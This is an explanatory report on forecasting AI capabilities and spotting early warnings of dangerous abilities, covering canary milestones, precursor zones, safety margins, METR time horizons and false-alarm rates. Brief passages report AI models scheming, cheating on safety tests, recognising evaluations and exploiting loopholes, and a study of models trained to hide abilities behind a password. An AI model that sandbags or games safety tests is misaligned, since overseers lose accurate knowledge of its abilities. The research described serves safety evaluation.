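AI models now do far better on questions about world events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025.

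The contest results differ from CUSP's partly because the AI systems differ. CUSP's main results are for single models, some of them years old, answering without a web search, while contest entrants can use newer models, search the news and combine several forecasts. Wu and colleagues also tested web searches restricted to material from before each model's training cutoff, but these helped only modestly with later advances.

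The questions differ too. A typical contest question might be whether a central bank will cut interest rates by September. The bank meets on known dates and has made the same decision many times, and its officials hint at their plans. A forecaster can start from how often such cuts happen and adjust the estimate as news comes in. But whether a new combination of methods will work may depend on an experiment that nobody has run. Comparable cases are rare, and a company that has the result may keep it secret until it makes an announcement.

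A question in a forecasting contest also specifies the result and the date, so the forecaster only has to give a probability. In early 2012, somebody could have asked whether the winner of that year's ImageNet contest would have an error rate below 20 percent. The first two ImageNet contests gave little reason to expect this, so a good forecaster, human or machine, would probably have said no. Only someone who already suspected that such a low error rate was possible would have thought to ask the question.

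## Spotting precursors of dangerous capabilities

People who want early notice of dangerous abilities in AI models have to decide what to test for, just as forecasters can only answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. They can watch ingredients outside the model, such as chips, datasets, training methods and software tools, or look for precursory capabilities in the model itself. A precursory capability is a lesser ability that a model must have before it can have a more dangerous one.

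Ingredients tend to give earlier but vaguer warning than precursory capabilities do. An observer could have read about the combination of ingredients in AlexNet almost three years ahead without learning how well it would work. Precursory capabilities appear later, but they can be observed in a real model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find serious software flaws but barely exploit them, and two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could do both. Anyone can follow chip sales and published papers, but only the developer and any testers it lets in can examine an unreleased model.

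### Mapping warning signs with experts

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use the word for milestones in AI research that warn of larger advances. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to a particular event.
2. They draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible.
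3. They choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that blocks the way to an important later milestone.

The questions have to fit what each expert knows. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into human-level AI, but does know the limits of the methods they use every day. The organisers can turn each limit into a milestone.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's two examples is the use of AI to manipulate voters. People who run online influence campaigns might explain that targets stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a program. Language ability would then be the bottleneck, and a second group, including linguists and machine-learning researchers, would map the skills that lead to more convincing programs. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise feelings in a text, could be the canary,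 or early warning sign.

Chatbots largely removed this bottleneck less than two years later, so a regulator who had followed the example would have been watching the right field. The suggested canary was less useful, because language models learned many language skills at once by predicting text, rather than one after another in an order that a map could show.

The other example concerns AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts about the limits of current methods, and she and Whittlestone drew the arrows between the resulting milestones themselves. They found three candidate canaries: representations that keep the parts of a problem separate, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. They thought the first might underlie mathematical reasoning. Language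 models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but without an agreed test for such representations, nobody could tell whether the models had developed them first, which made this canary a poor warning.

Cremer and Whittlestone say their map is far from definitive and that only trials can show how accurate the method is. They also recognise that a good map of the route to powerful AI might help people build it sooner. They favour a low bar for choosing canaries because they would rather monitor some that turn out not to matter than miss an important one. Whether that is sensible depends on how many false alarms result and what people do about each one.

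### Zones of precursory capabilities

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, break a dangerous capability down into smaller ones. They borrow the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident. Each precursory capability has to be a "but for" skill, one without which the next step is impossible. In their analogy, a thief who wants to empty a bank vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

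They sort these skills into zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their own example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first zone contains the ability to reason about itself, and the last contains the ability to cheat on safety tests without anyone noticing. A simplified version for hacking might look like this:

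| Zone | Ability | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explains what an unfamiliar program does | almost none, since every coding assistant can do it |
| 2 | recognises a flaw when someone points to the right lines | low |
| 3 | finds flaws in a whole program and confirms them | moderate |
| 4 | writes working exploits in a practice system | high, but perhaps only months ahead |
| Red line | breaks into well-defended networks without human help | too late |

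The early zones contain skills that are also useful for harmless work, so every good programming model would trigger a warning. Warnings based on the later zones are more informative but leave less time to respond. If Anthropic's tests are representative, the gap between zones 3 and 4 was about two months in 2026.

The "but for" rule is more useful for ruling out danger than for predicting it. If a skill is necessary for a dangerous ability, a model without it can't have that ability, but having the skill isn't enough, since the model may lack several other requirements. Lacking the skill also doesn't rule out danger if there is another route to the same result. For example, a model that can't write an exploit might use one that somebody else has published.

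Pistillo and Stix also want developers to report precursory capabilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them. In 2024, developers published most of this information on the day they released a model or later. OpenAI, for example, published its safety document for GPT-4o nearly three months after the model. Earlier reports would give governments more time, but they would also expose sensitive descriptions of unfinished models to more people, so Pistillo and Stix recommend that the institutes restrict access to the reports or even classify them.

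### Forecasting an ability from inside the model

Both methods rely on abilities that a tester can observe from outside. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside small transformers for an earlier sign of a simple ability. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later contains "Mrs" again, a language model should predict "Okafor" next. Models do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

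An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The vector for "Okafor" now records that it follows "Mrs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" searches for a token that follows "Mrs". It finds "Okafor" and makes that token more likely to come next.

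In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described how induction heads form abruptly during training, and argued that they help models learn from examples in a prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A transformer with only one layer can't do this. In a deeper one, a previous-token head has to form first, which makes it a natural precursor.

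Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and the same settings, and differed only in their random seeds. The other 15 were negatives, runs in which the ability could not develop. Ten learned from text without repetitions, and five had only one layer. Howe counted the ability as present when a model's loss was at least 2 lower on repeated text in two consecutive tests. A loss lower by 2 means the typical probability of the correct token is about seven times higher (*e*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.4).

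In the 30 normal runs, the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15 percent of the time the ability took to appear. Models that formed the head earlier also gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means exactly the same order. The ordinary training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

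Howe used 15 of these runs to set a forecast window of 300 steps, and the ability appeared inside that window in all of the other 15. The middle of the window was at most 150 steps off, while always guessing the middle of the range would have been up to 875 steps off. Howe then recorded the rule publicly and tested it, unchanged, on new models. It was right for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks that learned a different artificial language.

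Howe then tried to make the rule fail. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful in its own right, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Howe then added a second condition, that the model must already be slightly better at copying repeated text when the head is present. The combined signal gave no false alarms in these ten runs, and in the runs where the ability did appear, the signal came a median of 1,900 steps earlier.

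The combined signal gave no false alarms across all 33 negatives. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A signal with a true false-alarm rate of 9 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of giving no false alarms in a sample this size. By the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent for the ten runs designed to fool the signal.

The forecast also failed when Howe halved the learning rate. The gap between the head and the ability became 2.27 times as long, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps no longer worked. The warning sign's relative timing was more stable. Across 80 runs, the sign appeared at about 84 percent of the time the ability took to develop. If the sign appears at step 10,000, this predicts the ability at about step 11,900, with a range from 11,100 to 13,600. The new rule was right in all five runs of a further test.

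Howe doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models, the most capable ones, and gives several reasons. Nobody knows the internal precursors of most dangerous abilities. Companies train each large model once, so they have no comparison runs in which an ability can't develop. A new training method may change the timing, and Howe can't explain why the figure is 84 percent. All the training ran on a single gaming GPU and involved one simple ability, whereas hacking a network requires many. Three families of larger public models formed the precursor before the ability, but their developers had saved too few intermediate versions to show exactly when each appeared.

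Even if the method worked for a frontier model, it would give little warning. If an ability appeared on day 100 of a training run, the warning would come on about day 84. About 16 days is enough time to schedule a test or restrict access to the model, but not to prepare the rest of the world.

### Thresholds and safety margins

Companies mostly rely on testing what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans typically set capability thresholds and list the safeguards a company must have in place before a model crosses one. A safety margin is the distance between the level at which the company acts and the level it considers dangerous. It must be large enough to allow for any progress before the next test and any abilities the last test missed.

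Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set an alert threshold low enough that a model should not become dangerous before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements to a finished model.

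The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who follow it must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Their safety margins should allow for later improvements, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or probabilities.

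This comes close to requiring a forecast that passes the four-step foresight test, since the forecast needs a result and a date, and its assumptions could include the ingredients. But companies send the forecasts to regulators and don't have to publish more than a summary, so outsiders may never be able to score them.

Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A revision can clarify a vague threshold, but it also makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. No fixed margin can fully protect against such a change, because its size is based on assumptions about how fast models improve.

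### Better elicitation after the test

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and extra training used to bring out what a model can do. A test with poor elicitation underestimates the model's abilities, which may only become clear when someone later finds a better way to use it. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

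In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser, having it write several answers and pick one, or running it inside a program that breaks tasks into steps. For each improvement, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit. Most improvements matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning for such an improvement typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

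These gains are large compared with the usual margins. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a single fivefold gain equals roughly a year of growth and would exceed a fourfold margin. The comparison is rough because an improvement that helps greatly with one kind of task may do nothing for another. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own.

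Later results support this. In 2024, Palisade Research solved 95 percent of a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles with a simple agent that could use ordinary tools and try several times. Earlier that year, Google DeepMind had reported 29 percent on the same set. Palisade used newer models, which explains part of the difference. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached AISI's token limit, so a higher limit might have raised its score.

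Testers can reduce the gap by training the model on the task. In another 2024 study, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues taught models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. However, the testers in this study already knew what the hidden ability was and could produce good examples of it. Testers may have no examples to train on for an attack that no human expert can carry out.

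### How fast a margin can disappear

METR's 50 percent time horizons show how fast a safety margin can shrink. Public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

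Suppose a company considers a certain horizon dangerous and sets its alarm at a quarter of that length. The margin is two doublings, or 7.2 months. If the company tests every six months and a model crosses the alarm level the day after a test, the company finds out about five weeks before models reach the dangerous horizon. At the earlier pace of a little under two doublings a year, it would have had at least six months.

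Measurements of the horizon have become less precise as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is over 12 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress at the November pace. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need.

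*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR treats human completion times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November pace, that is more than four months of progress. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single model's position on it, but whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on its position.

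*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A margin of two doublings in task length could therefore last a long time on one part of the scale and hardly any time on another.

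Cotra's forecast shows how quickly an expert's view can change. In mid-January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks and one new model later, she wrote that the forecast felt much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November was close to her original figure, although the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

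In May, METR (2026) also assessed a report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even months later, two groups of specialists with access to internal data could thus disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

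The public can't settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises one of them as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A safety margin set for the earlier rate would last about three quarters as long as planned at 1.3 times that rate, and a third as long at 3 times.

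An October review covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

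If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, every stronger model needs a new safety argument. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a review that takes three months to write may describe models whose horizons are already about half as long as those of the newest ones.

### One real alarm in seven

Suppose that 12 of the 1,225 possible pairs of 50 ingredients would lead to a dangerous capability jump, and that a monitor flags 80 percent of the 12 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, the results are:

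| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that matter | 9.6 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Other pairs | 60.7 | 1,152.3 | 1,213 |
| All pairs | 70.3 | 1,154.7 | 1,225 |

Only 9.6 of 70.3 alarms are real, or about one in seven, even though the monitor correctly clears 95 percent of harmless pairs. There are so many more harmless pairs that the few percent wrongly flagged outnumber the dangerous pairs it catches. The monitor also misses two or three dangerous pairs. If 12 of the 19,600 possible triples were dangerous and the monitor was equally accurate, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

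A second test of the flagged pairs would help a great deal. If it was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, 7.7 real alarms and 3.0 false ones would remain, so 72 percent of the alarms would be real. But the two tests together would miss 4.3 of the 12 dangerous pairs instead of 2.4. In practice, the second test would probably repeat some of the first's mistakes, since both would draw on the same published research.

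At one real alarm in seven, a response is worth its cost if dealing with a real alarm prevents more than about seven times as much harm as the response costs. Some responses easily meet this condition:

| Response to each alarm | Total for 70 alarms | Sensible? |
|---|---|---|
| one day of an expert's time | 70 working days | yes |
| a small experiment for $10,000 | $700,000 | yes, for a government or large company |
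| two weeks of safety tests before a release | almost three years, if done one after another | only for alarms that pass a cheaper test first |
| a one-month pause in training | almost six years | no |

Despite the last row, a pause may sometimes be justified. A one-in-seven chance that a particular model could cause a catastrophe would be intolerable. But an alarm about a pair of ingredients is much weaker evidence of danger, because someone still has to combine the two, make the combination work and use the result to do harm. False alarms also make people less willing to believe later warnings, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 did.

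Another response that takes little effort is to rethink existing plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments decide in advance which observable events will trigger a rethink. One example is an AI completing a software project of several weeks on its own. If that means three 40-hour weeks, or 120 hours, it is a little over two doublings from the 27 hours of November 2026. At the pace METR measured, a model would complete such a project half the time by about the middle of 2027. A government that reviewed its plans once a year might be too late, so Sarma and colleagues call for more frequent monitoring of several signs at once.

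### Four practical proposals

Researchers could test each flagged combination at several scales, because a single small experiment can miss its value. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, and prompting language models to write out their reasoning steps helped only very large ones. Three training runs at 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cost about $117,000 at MIT FutureTech's price for rented chips. The two smaller runs account for only a tenth of this, and they show whether the benefit grows with scale. Testing all 70 flagged pairs would cost about $8 million. But some abilities might appear only at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more, where each run costs over $10 million and would create the dangerous model that the test was meant to help predict.

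Another proposal is to record forecasts before the outcome is known and keep the false alarms in the record. This is the only way to find out whether a monitor catches 80 percent of dangerous combinations or wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others. It requires little more than staff time. Howe's study benefited from recording predictions in advance, because several turned out to be wrong and the ten false alarms led to a better rule. But dangerous jumps are rare, and even three successes in three attempts would be weak evidence about the fourth, so forecasters would have to practise on more frequent events, such as benchmark scores. Publishing a list of promising dangerous combinations could also help people who want to cause harm, though forecasters could deposit it with a government institute instead.

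Builders of AI models know about results that outsiders have not seen, which is a good reason to interview both groups. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that speeds up AI research. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of such research, half expected companies to keep the models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the half who expect companies to keep them are right, outside experts will have less and less evidence to work with.

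Interviews cost little, apart from the legal work needed to let employees speak freely, but the answers may not be reliable. Builders' careers and shares depend on how people see their company, and OpenAI's staff badly misjudged the public's response to ChatGPT. Field and colleagues also didn't have a random sample, because only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. Disagreement between builders and outsiders may still be informative, because interviewers can ask each side what evidence would change its mind.

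Finally, developers could retest a model whenever they give it a new tool or change how they train it. Howe's forecast failed after a change in the learning rate, and the gains that Davidson and colleagues measured all came after the main training. The EU's Code already calls for lighter tests at set points during development, such as when a model gets more compute for its answers. Full tests take weeks and developers change their models constantly, so they would need a quick test to decide when a full one is necessary, though the quick test would also produce misses and false alarms.

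Retesting also works only if the developer knows about the change. Once anyone can download a model's parameters, thousands of people can add tools or train it further without telling the developer, who can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. For these models, the safety margin at release has to cover every improvement others might make afterwards.
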